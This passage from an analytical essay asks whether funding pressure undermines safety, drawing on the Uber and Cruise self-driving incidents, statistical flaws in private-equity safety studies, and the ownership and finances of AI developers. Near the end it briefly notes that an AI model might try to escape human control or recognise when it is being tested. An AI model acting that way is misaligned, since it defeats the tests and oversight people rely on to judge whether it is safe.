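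After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority. Both systems were running together when testing resumed nine months later. Uber could probably have solved the problem before the crash if it had been willing to delay testing.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, and told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. The Tempe centre's 254 operators could now work alone instead of in 127 pairs, so Uber could roughly double its testing without hiring anyone. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and there was no second person in the car to notice if she was watching television.

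Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the videos. It caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of this operator before the crash. The self-driving unit had no safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

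Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away, and removed the one-second delay. It also set up a separate safety department and limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation, the newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

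### Evidence of pressure from funding and deadlines

The NTSB did not mention funding or deadlines in its findings. The evidence of funding or deadline pressure comes from journalists, who relied heavily on anonymous employees. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) relays a *New York Times* report that Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018 and had removed the second operator despite some employees' safety concerns.

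Uber was far from ready in March 2018, when it was struggling to average 20 km between operator interventions, according to Autofile. Waymo reported an average of nearly 9,000 km in California. Differences in roads and in what counts as an intervention could explain some of that gap, but surely not all of it.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the unit when he took over in 2017, according to the same newspaper, quoted in Boing Boing (2018). He was due to visit Arizona in April 2018, and the team there wanted to give him a ride without any interventions. Seven current and former employees told Business Insider that the unit's leaders feared he would cancel the project and end their very well-paid jobs.

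In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

The timing looks bad, but the email gave safety as the reason. If the car braked suddenly for something that wasn't there, an inattentive driver behind might hit it. Business Insider's full article says the desire to please the boss "may" have played a part, but *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, a shorter version by Matousek and Bort, drops the "may". The engineers' reason is plausible, because software that brakes for shadows is dangerous. But if the software was that unreliable, Uber could have kept the car off public roads or driven it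 more slowly, as it later did. Pressure to show progress better explains Uber's decision to keep testing at 45 mph than the engineers' decision to limit the braking.

Former employees also described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had since ended them. In its safety report, Uber admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". A company that values long runs of miles without intervention may discourage operators from taking control when they should, because doing so ends the run.

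Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, also warned Uber's executives by email that its cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to The Information. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

Pressure from Uber's outside shareholders is harder to link to the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that investors worried about the unit's losses were pushing Khosrowshahi to spin it off or find outside money, but that was a year after Herzberg's death. A month later, Toyota (2019) announced that it, its supplier Denso and a SoftBank fund would invest $1bn in the unit, valuing it at $7.25bn. Before the crash, the threat that employees described came from Uber's own chief executive.

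### Why a unit facing closure takes risks

Suppose a self-driving unit has a 50% chance of losing its funding next year, and its survival is worth $100m to its managers. Testing with one operator per car would produce more miles to show the parent company and cut the chance of losing funding to 40%. It would also raise the chance of a fatal crash, which would close the unit, from 1% to 3%. The unit's overall chance of surviving rises from 49.5% to 58.2%, which is worth $8.7m to its managers. If a fatal crash does $1bn of harm to the victim, the parent company and everyone else, the extra risk costs them $20m on average.

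The managers take the gamble because they may lose their jobs anyway, so they have less to lose from a crash than managers with secure jobs. This resembles Shavell's problem, except that the parent company could have paid for the harm. The managers who made the decisions had much less at stake than the company did.

Stein expected start-ups to feel little pressure over current profits, but investors then have to judge them by other signs, such as miles driven or a smooth demonstration. A passenger on a short ride will notice sudden braking, but probably won't learn whether the car can recognise someone pushing a bicycle at night.

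### Cruise and the video

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car also hit her. Cruise says that its car could not have avoided hitting her, but that the car then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Cruise tried to send regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but the regulators received only part of it because of poor internet connections, according to Electrek (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the company had left out details of the collision in its first meetings with regulators, Self Drive News reports. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the SEC were also investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive.

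Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that Cruise had not intended to deceive anyone, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). Even if that is right, an internet fault doesn't explain why nobody told the regulators about the dragging. Press summaries of the firm's 195-page report may also be unreliable. Luu read five news stories about it and suspected that the writers of four hadn't read the report.

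The report can't show whether GM was pressing Cruise to expand quickly, which matters most for judging the role of money. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the law firm's clients included both companies. He found that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, and almost nothing about dealings between the two. A company that needs permits to carry passengers, and passengers to impress investors, has an obvious motive to play down a collision, but that doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

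In 2024 GM gave up on robotaxis and turned to self-driving technology for personal cars, according to a TechCrunch article cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025). GM may have lost confidence in Cruise because of the collision, but the expense of continuing could have been enough reason to stop.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has also lost money for years and has raised funds from outside investors as well as Alphabet, yet its published safety record is good. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared its crashes with those of human drivers over 56.7m miles with no human driver, splitting them into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most relative to human drivers. Kusano and colleagues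 (2024) had earlier found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers, over 7.1m miles.

Waymo has a stake in these results, and human crash rates are hard to measure because people don't report every minor collision. The researchers adjusted for underreporting and for the kinds of road. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a partial check that doesn't depend on Waymo's mileage, because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the federal regulator. Its results are consistent with these, but it can't show how often Waymo's cars crash.

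Insurance claims are another check, since people who think a Waymo car has damaged their property have good reason to file one. Over 25.3m miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This isn't fully independent evidence either, because Tilia Gode and Trent Victor worked on both the 56.7m-mile study and an earlier study of Waymo's insurance claims.

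These comparisons are strongest for common crashes. American roads have roughly one death per 80m miles, so human drivers would average less than one death over 56.7m miles. Even over 200m miles, which Waymo passed in February 2026, they would average only two or three. Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, so recalls and regulators' investigations can reveal problems that a low crash rate does not.

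### Three companies are too few

Waymo loses money and depends on investors, yet its cars crash far less often than human drivers. We can't conclude from this that its funding made it safer than Uber or Cruise. Uber was testing unfinished software with a human operator in 2018, while Waymo's results come from later, more mature technology with no one at the wheel. The leaders of Uber's self-driving unit feared it would be closed, but they also ran it without a safety department, which a well-funded team could have done too.

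Regulation also differed. Arizona let Uber test without applying for approval, while San Francisco had stopped Uber's tests after its cars ran red lights in 2016. Chen and Shladover (2024), cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars within San Francisco. Their comparison controls for differences between cities, but not for differences in software or management.

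Safety can also affect funding. Investors may be patient with Waymo because its cars rarely crash, and GM may have lost patience with Cruise partly because of the collision. A comparison of the companies would then show steadier funding at the safer one, even if funding had no influence on safety.

The large studies of buyouts, debt and stock-market pressure don't settle the question, because they mostly follow established businesses with regular revenue. A better study would follow many venture-backed companies in one industry and count something that outsiders record, such as product recalls, reports of faulty medical devices or data breaches. Researchers could check whether these incidents become more common as a company's cash runs low. They would still need cash shortages with a cause unrelated to safety, such as an investor having less to spend because its holdings in other industries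 have collapsed. As with defects at Boeing's suppliers, a rise in recalls could also mean that a company was looking harder for faults.

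## Why ownership effects on safety are hard to measure

Three self-driving companies are too few to compare, but even studies of thousands of workplaces or patients can mislead, because their results depend on which firms researchers compare, what they count as harm, and which firms they classify as owned by private equity.

### How funds choose companies

Most studies of ownership changes use some version of this equation:

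y_it = α_i + λ_t + βD_it + error

Here y_it is the injury rate at workplace i in year t, and D_it is 1 if private equity owns the workplace that year and 0 if not. λ_t covers anything that affects every workplace that year, such as a recession. α_i, called a fixed effect, is the workplace's usual injury rate. β is the estimated effect of private equity ownership on the injury rate. Because every workplace has its own α_i, β isn't biased if funds prefer dangerous factories or safe ones, as long as the difference in safety is lasting.

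Fixed effects can't remove a change that happens around the time of the sale. Suppose a factory usually has 6 injuries per 100 workers, then has an unlucky year with 9, and its owner sells it to a private equity fund. The rate would probably return to about 6 whoever bought the factory, but the estimated effect of the fund's ownership would include part of that fall. This is less of a concern in Cohn and colleagues' study of injuries after buyouts, because the purchased workplaces started with about the same injury rate as the others.

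Researchers also check whether the two groups were following the same trend before the purchase, but this check can miss small differences. If injuries at the purchased workplaces had been falling by an extra 0.15 per 100 workers each year, researchers would not detect the difference with a margin of error of 0.2. Over four years the difference adds up to 0.6, which is most of the smaller estimate that Cohn and colleagues report (0.74). Earlier trends also don't show what a buyer expects to happen next. For example, a fund might choose a factory because the previous owner had already ordered safer machines.

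### Changes in who is served

Suppose a hospital treats 900 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 100 frail ones, of whom 20% die. Its overall death rate is 3.8%. If a new owner turns away half of the frail patients, the rate falls to 2.9% with no improvement in care. The 50 turned away go to nearby hospitals and raise the death rate there. If those hospitals are in the comparison group, the new owner looks even better.

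Adjusting for recorded illnesses accounts for differences in patients' frailty only if the records show which patients are frail. Kannan and colleagues faced this problem when they found that deaths during hospital stays fell after buyouts while transfers to other hospitals rose.

Garcia-Gomez and colleagues used a better method in their Dutch study, where they could follow people who had worked at a company before its buyout even if they later left. A hospital study could similarly follow everyone who lived in the hospital's area before the purchase, wherever they went for treatment. Many of those people would never need the hospital, so the measured effect would be small, but it would include the effect on anyone the hospital turned away.

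### Estimates that apply to some people

An instrument such as distance to a nursing home accounts for unrecorded differences between patients, but it measures the effect only on those whose choice it changes. The 11% increase in deaths that Gupta and colleagues report is estimated from the roughly 20% of patients who chose by distance. Similarly, the Russell index method covers only companies near the boundary between two indexes.

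People tend to omit these limits when they repeat the figure. In July 2026 the journalist Ronan Farrow published a video about private equity in hospitals and nursing homes. Common Dreams' *In Viral Video, Journalist Ronan Farrow Explains How Private Equity Is Destroying* (2026) quotes him as saying that private equity ownership can raise patient mortality "by up to 11%", and that this meant more than 20,000 deaths. The 11% is a central estimate, not a maximum, and it comes from short-stay nursing home patients, not hospital patients. The death toll also depends on assuming that the effect was the same for patients whose choice of nursing home didn't depend on distance.

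*How Should We Assess Quality of Health Care Services* (La Forgia and McDevitt, 2025) reviewed several prominent studies and concluded that private equity has no universally good or bad effect on the quality of care. The results depended on the sector and on what researchers measured.

### Purchases in different years

Funds buy companies in different years, and this can bias the usual difference-in-differences estimate even without selection bias. The table shows injuries per 100 workers at two factories. Without a buyout, both rates would have stayed at 10.

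| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A, bought at the start of year 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Factory B, bought at the start of year 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Each buyout cuts injuries by 1 in its first year, and the buyout of A cuts them by 3 in its second year. The average reduction over the three years of private equity ownership (two at A and one at B) is about 1.7, but applying the equation above to these six numbers gives an effect of exactly zero.

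The equation averages two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, A's injuries fall by 1 while B's stay the same, so the estimate is a reduction of 1, which is correct. From year 2 to year 3, the equation treats B as the newly bought factory and A as the comparison. B's injuries fall by 1, but A's fall by 2 because its buyout is still taking effect. The buyout of B therefore appears to raise injuries by 1, and the average of the two estimates is zero.

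Estimates of a buyout's effect are biased when the effect grows over time and researchers use firms that funds have already bought as the comparison. Cohn and colleagues found that injuries barely changed in the first year and fell in the second, so the effect did grow. But they largely avoided the bias by comparing the purchased workplaces with ones that private equity had not bought. The estimates by Gupta and colleagues should also be fairly safe, because nursing homes that funds never bought outnumbered the purchased ones by more than six to one. The risk of bias is greatest in samples where nearly every firm is eventually bought.

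### Injuries that nobody records

Employers write the injury logs that American researchers use, and the logs miss many injuries. Researchers can estimate how many by comparing the logs with a second list, such as workers' compensation claims. Suppose the logs contain 400 injuries, the claims contain 500, and 250 appear on both lists. The logs then contain half of the injuries on the claims list. If they also contain half of the injuries not on that list, the true total is 800. Rosenman and colleagues used this kind of method in Michigan and estimated in 2006 that the national survey based on employers' logs missed 68% of work injuries and illnesses.

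The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an injury more likely to appear on the other. But serious injuries are more likely to appear on both, so the true total may be even higher than the estimate.

Undercounting distorts the percentage change in injuries only if the share of injuries recorded changes, which can happen when a new owner changes how much workers report. If a workplace always records 60% of its injuries, a 10% fall in real injuries will appear as a 10% fall in recorded ones. But suppose a workplace has 10 injuries per 100 workers every year, and the share it records drops from 60% to 52% after a buyout. Recorded injuries fall from 6 to 5.2 per 100 workers, or 13%, although the workplace is no safer. Cohn and colleagues found a fall of about this size, so their check against surprise inspections is very important.

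### Disasters too rare to count

Explosions are harder to hide than sprains, but there are too few of them. Suppose plants with one kind of owner have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year (p₁) and plants with another kind have a 2 in 1,000 chance (p₂). The number of plant-years a study needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The squared sum is 7.84, the bracket is 0.002995 and the denominator is 0.000001, so n is about 23,500. Over that time, one group would have about 23 or 24 disasters and the other about 47.

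One industry benchmark that ranked BP's Texas City refinery covered 82 American refineries. If half of them had each kind of owner, collecting 23,500 plant-years in each group would take about 570 years. Detecting a tenfold difference in risk would take only roughly 1,000 plant-years per group, but that is still about 26 years of data, and few people expect ownership to matter that much.

Researchers can instead count warning signs, such as leaks. If 1 plant in 10 has a serious leak each year under one kind of owner and 2 in 10 do under the other, the same formula shows that a study needs about 200 plant-years per group. This works only if the warning sign rises and falls with the risk of disaster. Everyday injuries did not track that risk at Texas City, so process safety needs its own measures.

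### Inquiries after accidents

Accident inquiries can examine a disaster in much more detail than a statistical study can. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board showed that managers at the Texas City refinery turned down a safer vent system partly to save money. But it is harder for an inquiry to show that such decisions are unusual. If 80% of all refineries cut their maintenance budgets, investigators of explosions at ten refineries will find cuts at about eight of them, even if the cuts don't affect the risk of an explosion.

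Finding out whether cost cuts affect safety requires studying plants that didn't explode as closely as those that did. The Baker panel did this to some extent by reviewing BP's four other American refineries as well as the one that exploded. But BP owned all five, so the comparison could not show whether a different kind of owner would have done better.

### How many hospitals private equity owns

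Studies of ownership also need to know who owns what. Two counts of American hospitals from October 2026 seem to disagree badly.

Estimates of private equity's share of U.S. hospitals vary. *Three Facts About Private Equity in the U.S. Hospital Sector* estimates that private equity owned 3.5% of short-term acute-care hospitals in 2024, with 2.5% of the beds and 1.8% of the discharges (summarised in Savat, 2026, *Private equity owns less than 4% of U.S. hospitals, WashU research finds*). The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns on the industry's effects, puts the share at nearly one in eight private hospitals, and its *Private Equity Hospital Tracker* (2026) lists 561 hospitals.

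Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the kinds of hospital they count. Only 162 of the 561 are acute-care hospitals, which treat emergencies such as heart attacks and broken hips. The rest are mainly rehabilitation, psychiatric and long-term hospitals, which the 3.5% figure excludes. The campaign group also excludes government hospitals from its total, which raises private equity's share.

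*Association of Medicaid Unwinding With Hospital Financial Outcomes* counts 3,242 short-term general acute-care hospitals, so the two estimates can be made roughly comparable.

| Count | Owned by private equity | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group, all types | 561 | 4,714 non-government hospitals | 11.9% |
| Campaign group, acute care only | 162 | 3,242 acute-care hospitals | 5.0% |
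| *Three Facts* | about 113 (implied) | 3,242 acute-care hospitals | 3.5% |

The remaining gap is about 50 hospitals. The campaign group's acute-care figure may include small rural hospitals that the study excludes. The group also counts joint ventures with nonprofit hospitals, and chains that have returned to the stock market but are still owned in large part by a fund. Two of those chains, Ardent and Surgery Partners, together have 47 hospitals, which could account for most of the gap if the study treats a return to the stock market as the end of private equity ownership, as it did with HCA in 2011.

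Both figures are reasonable answers to different questions, but "one in eight" can easily mislead. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project had counted 447 hospitals in July, and the increase of 114 since then came almost entirely from the purchase of Select Medical. That company ran 103 critical illness recovery hospitals and 41 rehabilitation hospitals in March 2026 (Select Medical, 2026), so buying it would hardly change private equity's share of acute-care hospitals. Popular Information opened an article with the one-in-eight figure and then cited the studies of complications and emergency deaths. Those studies have little bearing on a rehabilitation hospital with no emergency department.

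Changes in counting rules can also look like changes in ownership. The Week's *Private equity firms might be causing more deaths in hospital ERs* reported that the same group counted 488 private equity-owned hospitals in April 2025, or 8.5% of private hospitals. By July 2026, the group's count had fallen by 41, but the share had risen to 9.5%. Between those dates, the group began counting hospitals with the same owner and location as one, which cut the number of American hospitals on its list from 7,218 to 6,061.

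Estimates of private equity ownership also differ in whether they count past owners. The 11% of discharges that Cerullo and colleagues report for 2017 includes hospitals that private equity had already sold, such as HCA's, while the 1.8% covers only those it still owned in 2024.

### Purchases missing from the data

Incomplete lists of acquisitions can also bias estimates of private equity's effects. Kim, Naslund and colleagues (2026), in *A practitioner's guide to using data on private equity hospital acquisitions*, combined six commercial databases and found 555 short-term acute-care hospitals that had received private equity investment between 2000 and 2024. Among those databases, PitchBook listed 544 of the hospitals and Preqin listed only 333. A study that misses an acquisition may put the acquired hospital in the comparison group.

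Kannan and colleagues studied complications at 51 purchased hospitals, but Kim and colleagues applied the same criteria to a longer list of purchases and found 114. Some of the other 63 may have been legitimately excluded because they lacked usable data. At worst, all 63 were among the 259 comparison hospitals, so about a quarter of that group had also been purchased. In that case, if complications rose equally at every purchased hospital, the true increase would be about 6 per 10,000 stays instead of the estimated 4.6. Missing purchases therefore probably made the estimated harm too small, though they could have made it too large if the purchases missing from the databases turned out better than the recorded ones.

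Databases also mix different kinds of deal. In the combined list, 71% of the hospital purchases are leveraged buyouts, 20% are investments in listed companies, and 9% are growth financing. Kim and colleagues warn that these may have different effects, because a buyout usually brings control and heavy debt while the others mainly bring in money. A study that combines them could find a small average effect even if buyouts did serious harm.

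### Publication bias and funding

Publication bias makes effects look larger than they are, because journals are more likely to publish striking results and researchers may not submit dull ones. Suppose buyouts raise injuries by 2%, and every study's estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. An estimate has to reach 7.8% to be statistically significant. Only about 7 studies in 100 would find an increase that large, but if journals published only those, readers would think the effect was at least four times its true size.

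Researchers usually check for publication bias by testing whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. This requires many studies of the same question, but a review by Orewa and colleagues found only 12 on private equity in nursing homes, and these covered a variety of outcomes. Some null results do get published. Huang and Bowblis found no decline in quality at Ohio nursing homes, and Garcia-Gomez and colleagues found no change in workers' health.

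Publication bias may be worse where many teams use the same data. More than 60 papers reported effects of the SEC's short-selling trial, and nobody knows how many other teams looked for an effect, found none and did not publish.

Funding can influence which questions researchers ask, even if it doesn't change the answers. Miller notes that federal money partly paid for the study of emergency department deaths. Private equity firms generally don't have to disclose their acquisitions, let alone their maintenance budgets, so they have information that outsiders lack and can share it with researchers they expect to be friendly. A funder's interests are a reason to check a result but not to reject it. Checking is easier now that Kim and colleagues have published their list of deals and the code behind it.

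### A study that would persuade

A convincing study would compare companies that funds bought with companies whose agreed sale to a fund collapsed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a lender withdrawing. Funds wanted both groups, so selection would be much less of a problem. Researchers would have to exclude deals that failed because the buyer discovered something dangerous.

For hospitals, much of the other data exists. The list from Kim and colleagues covers purchases and sales, and the Lown Institute's *Tracking U.S. Hospital Ownership and Consolidation* records who owned more than 3,000 hospitals in each year from 2020 to 2025. Researchers could track deaths and injuries among everyone who lived near each hospital before the deal, and keep tracking them after the fund sold it. They could publish their methods before seeing the results, and report leveraged buyouts separately from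 minority stakes. A second team with a different funder could then repeat the analysis.

The main obstacle is that too few deals have fallen through. Kim and colleagues found only 141 completed hospital deals in 25 years, and there may be just a few dozen suitable failed ones. To get a precise answer, researchers might have to combine hospitals with nursing homes and hospices, even though private equity seems to affect each differently.

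## Which findings apply to AI developers

Even a flawless study of hospital buyouts would apply to AI developers only if the conditions that produced its result also existed at those companies. Some of those conditions depend on who owns the developers, and the common description of them as private companies with enormous losses is out of date.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3bn, the largest initial public offering in history according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed in June.

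OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 and cited safety concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026) reports a more ordinary reason, that OpenAI wanted to raise more private money first and was seeking $30bn. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI may list in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

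### Anthropic's operating results

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104bn on revenue of $33.2bn for the first nine months of 2026. Of that loss, $94.3bn came from revaluing financial instruments, mainly notes that investors can exchange for shares, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Suppose a company borrows $1bn through a note that the lender can exchange for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100bn to $300bn, the note is worth $3bn and the company records a $2bn loss without paying anyone.

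The operating loss, which leaves out such revaluations, was about $1.3bn, or 4% of revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567m in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5bn of computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts, and $2bn of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Over the nine months, its operations still brought in $6.6bn more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article about its shares.

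Anthropic is therefore close to breaking even, whereas Uber's self-driving unit depended on its parent company for money. OpenAI doesn't have to publish accounts like these while it is private, and xAI is only one part of SpaceX.

### Computing commitments and debt

News reports give very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing, because they count different contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417bn for future leases of computing capacity and infrastructure. *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026) gives a total of about $637bn for the contracts with seven named suppliers in the October filing. The largest figure, $895.4bn, comes from Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November and covers every purchase commitment and lease the company had signed by then, nearly all of them for computing.

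The $895.4bn leaves out some planned spending. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic also plans to spend $125bn to $150bn on Google's chips and more than $20bn with the chipmaker AMD, but those deals don't set a dollar amount.

These commitments are not debt. A computing contract gives a company capacity that it can sell to customers or use for safety tests, while repaying a buyout loan gives it little or nothing. Anthropic had only $6.2bn of debt at the end of September, all of it convertible notes issued to Amazon, and held $131.9bn in cash and short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

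But a fixed commitment resembles debt when sales fall short. In a post about the prospectus on thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic must pay for some of its cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage." Suppose a developer earns $100bn a year, owes $70bn for computing and has $20bn of other costs, leaving a profit of $10bn. If it pauses for safety reasons and its revenue falls 15%, it loses $5bn. If it could also cut its computing bill by 15%, it would still make a profit of $5.5bn.

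Anthropic isn't short of cash yet. It owes $69.8bn of its commitments within a year of September, about as much as its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its savings alone would cover nearly two years of payments at that level. CNN Chile puts the total due before the end of 2030 at $447.5bn, which implies that payments will rise to an average of about $116bn a year from October 2027. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could resemble the companies studied by Cohn and Wardlaw or Xu and Kim, which had more injuries or pollution when money was tight.

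### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. This rule is in the last version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its listing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Khaleej Times reports that the co-founders own only about 10% of the company. Each has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

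The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

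The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, though the directors it elects presumably could. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that its trustees look better suited to general governance than to AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

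This structure protects Anthropic from some of the pressures that researchers have linked to injuries in other industries. Neither a hostile buyer nor an activist investor of the kind Shi and colleagues studied could outvote the founders. The public-benefit duty also gives directors legal protection if they turn down profitable work.

The same structure protects the founders from shareholders who want more caution. Chowdhury and colleagues found that injuries rose when institutional investors were distracted, which suggests that their attention usually helps prevent injuries. At Anthropic, attentive investors could complain or sell, but they could not outvote the founders. Founder control is not in itself evidence of caution. Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.4% of the votes at Meta with 13.4% of the shares (The New Republic, 2026), under an arrangement that was not set up for AI safety.

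The founders also have a lot of money riding on the share price. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150bn at the offering price.

### The transfer table

The table lists seven conditions that the earlier findings depend on. "Strong" means the condition probably holds at all three developers, so findings that depend on it should carry over. "Partial" means it holds only at some of them or for some kinds of harm, and "weak" means it mostly doesn't hold. The grades don't measure how good the original studies were.

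| Condition, and a finding that depends on it | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyout debt: staffing fell most at nursing homes with large liabilities | No; little debt and a lot of cash | No buyout | No buyout; belongs to SpaceX | Weak |
| Planned resale: owners neglect safety that buyers can't see | Staff and early investors can sell soon; founders keep control | Probably, through a listing | SpaceX's shareholders can sell at any time | Partial |
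| Quality that customers can't see: nursing homes cut care and kept their patients | Yes, for rare dangers | Yes, for rare dangers | Probably | Strong |
| Harm to outsiders: factories polluted more when their parents' liability fell | Yes | Yes | Probably | Strong |
| Limited liability: owners take too little care if they can't pay for the harm | Only for a catastrophe | Only for a catastrophe | For a catastrophe, and perhaps for smaller harm | Partial |
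| Inspectors who can stop work: reactors had fewer malfunctions under profit-seeking owners | No | No | No | Weak |
| Revenue lost when unsafe: restaurants became cleaner after buyouts | For faults that customers notice | For faults that customers notice | Probably the same | Partial |

Several entries for xAI are guesses from the kind of technology it builds, because less is public about its finances and its accidents.

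### Debt and planned resale

The findings that depend on buyout debt apply poorly to AI developers because nobody has bought these companies with borrowed money. Two days before Anthropic listed, it planned to sell 825m shares, of which only 24m belonged to existing shareholders, so nearly all the proceeds would go into the company. This is growth financing, and the estimated 11% rise in nursing home deaths is very weak evidence about its effects. The grade could change, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would like the company to use debt in future.

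Planned share sales are more relevant. Early investors and employees had to agree not to sell their shares for a while after the listing. These lock-ups expire between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027 and could release up to 1.3bn shares, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), more than the 980m that Anthropic sold in its offering. In Stein's model, managers turn down more of the investments that shareholders can't see when they plan to sell more of their own shares soon or when the company needs to issue new ones. The founders' votes protect them from dismissal but don't remove this incentive.

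Analysts can add pressure once a company is listed. Thirteen analysts' forecasts of Anthropic's 2027 revenue range from $105bn to $153.9bn. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that only just met analysts' forecasts. But the evidence on stock-market pressure in other industries was mixed, and injuries fell after buyouts only at companies that had been listed.

OpenAI's investors will probably want a stock market listing so that they can sell their shares. A company preparing to list has to impress future buyers of its shares, which may push it to release products quickly but may also make it fix dangers that would frighten those buyers. SpaceX's shareholders can already sell, and they depend less on the success of xAI's models because SpaceX stands to receive up to $120.5bn from renting computing capacity to Anthropic.

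### Dangers that customers can't see

Customers can easily tell whether an AI model writes good code, but not whether it would help somebody make a weapon or try to escape human control in an untested situation. Even the developer may not know. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which limits how well the company can assess the model's safety. Nursing home inspectors face an easier problem, because a home's owner at least knows how many nurses work at night.

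Anthropic's customers are better informed than most patients, since about 250 of them each spent over $10m in a year and can pay experts to test what they buy. Outside groups also publish tests. In one from March 2026, only Claude and one other chatbot out of ten consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, according to The New Republic. Such tests can catch common faults, so the comparison with nursing homes is strong only for rare and severe dangers. Developers could neglect those dangers for years without losing customers, much as the injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery improved while leaks increased.

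Unlike nursing homes and refineries, AI developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic warns that flaws could pass to later models and be hard to find or remove, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at Wharton, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money to build more autonomous AI even though it admits that safety measures may not keep up. He called this "not an ordinary technology risk." If safety measures do fall behind, evidence from other industries may understate the damage a neglected fault can do.

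### Harm to outsiders and limited liability

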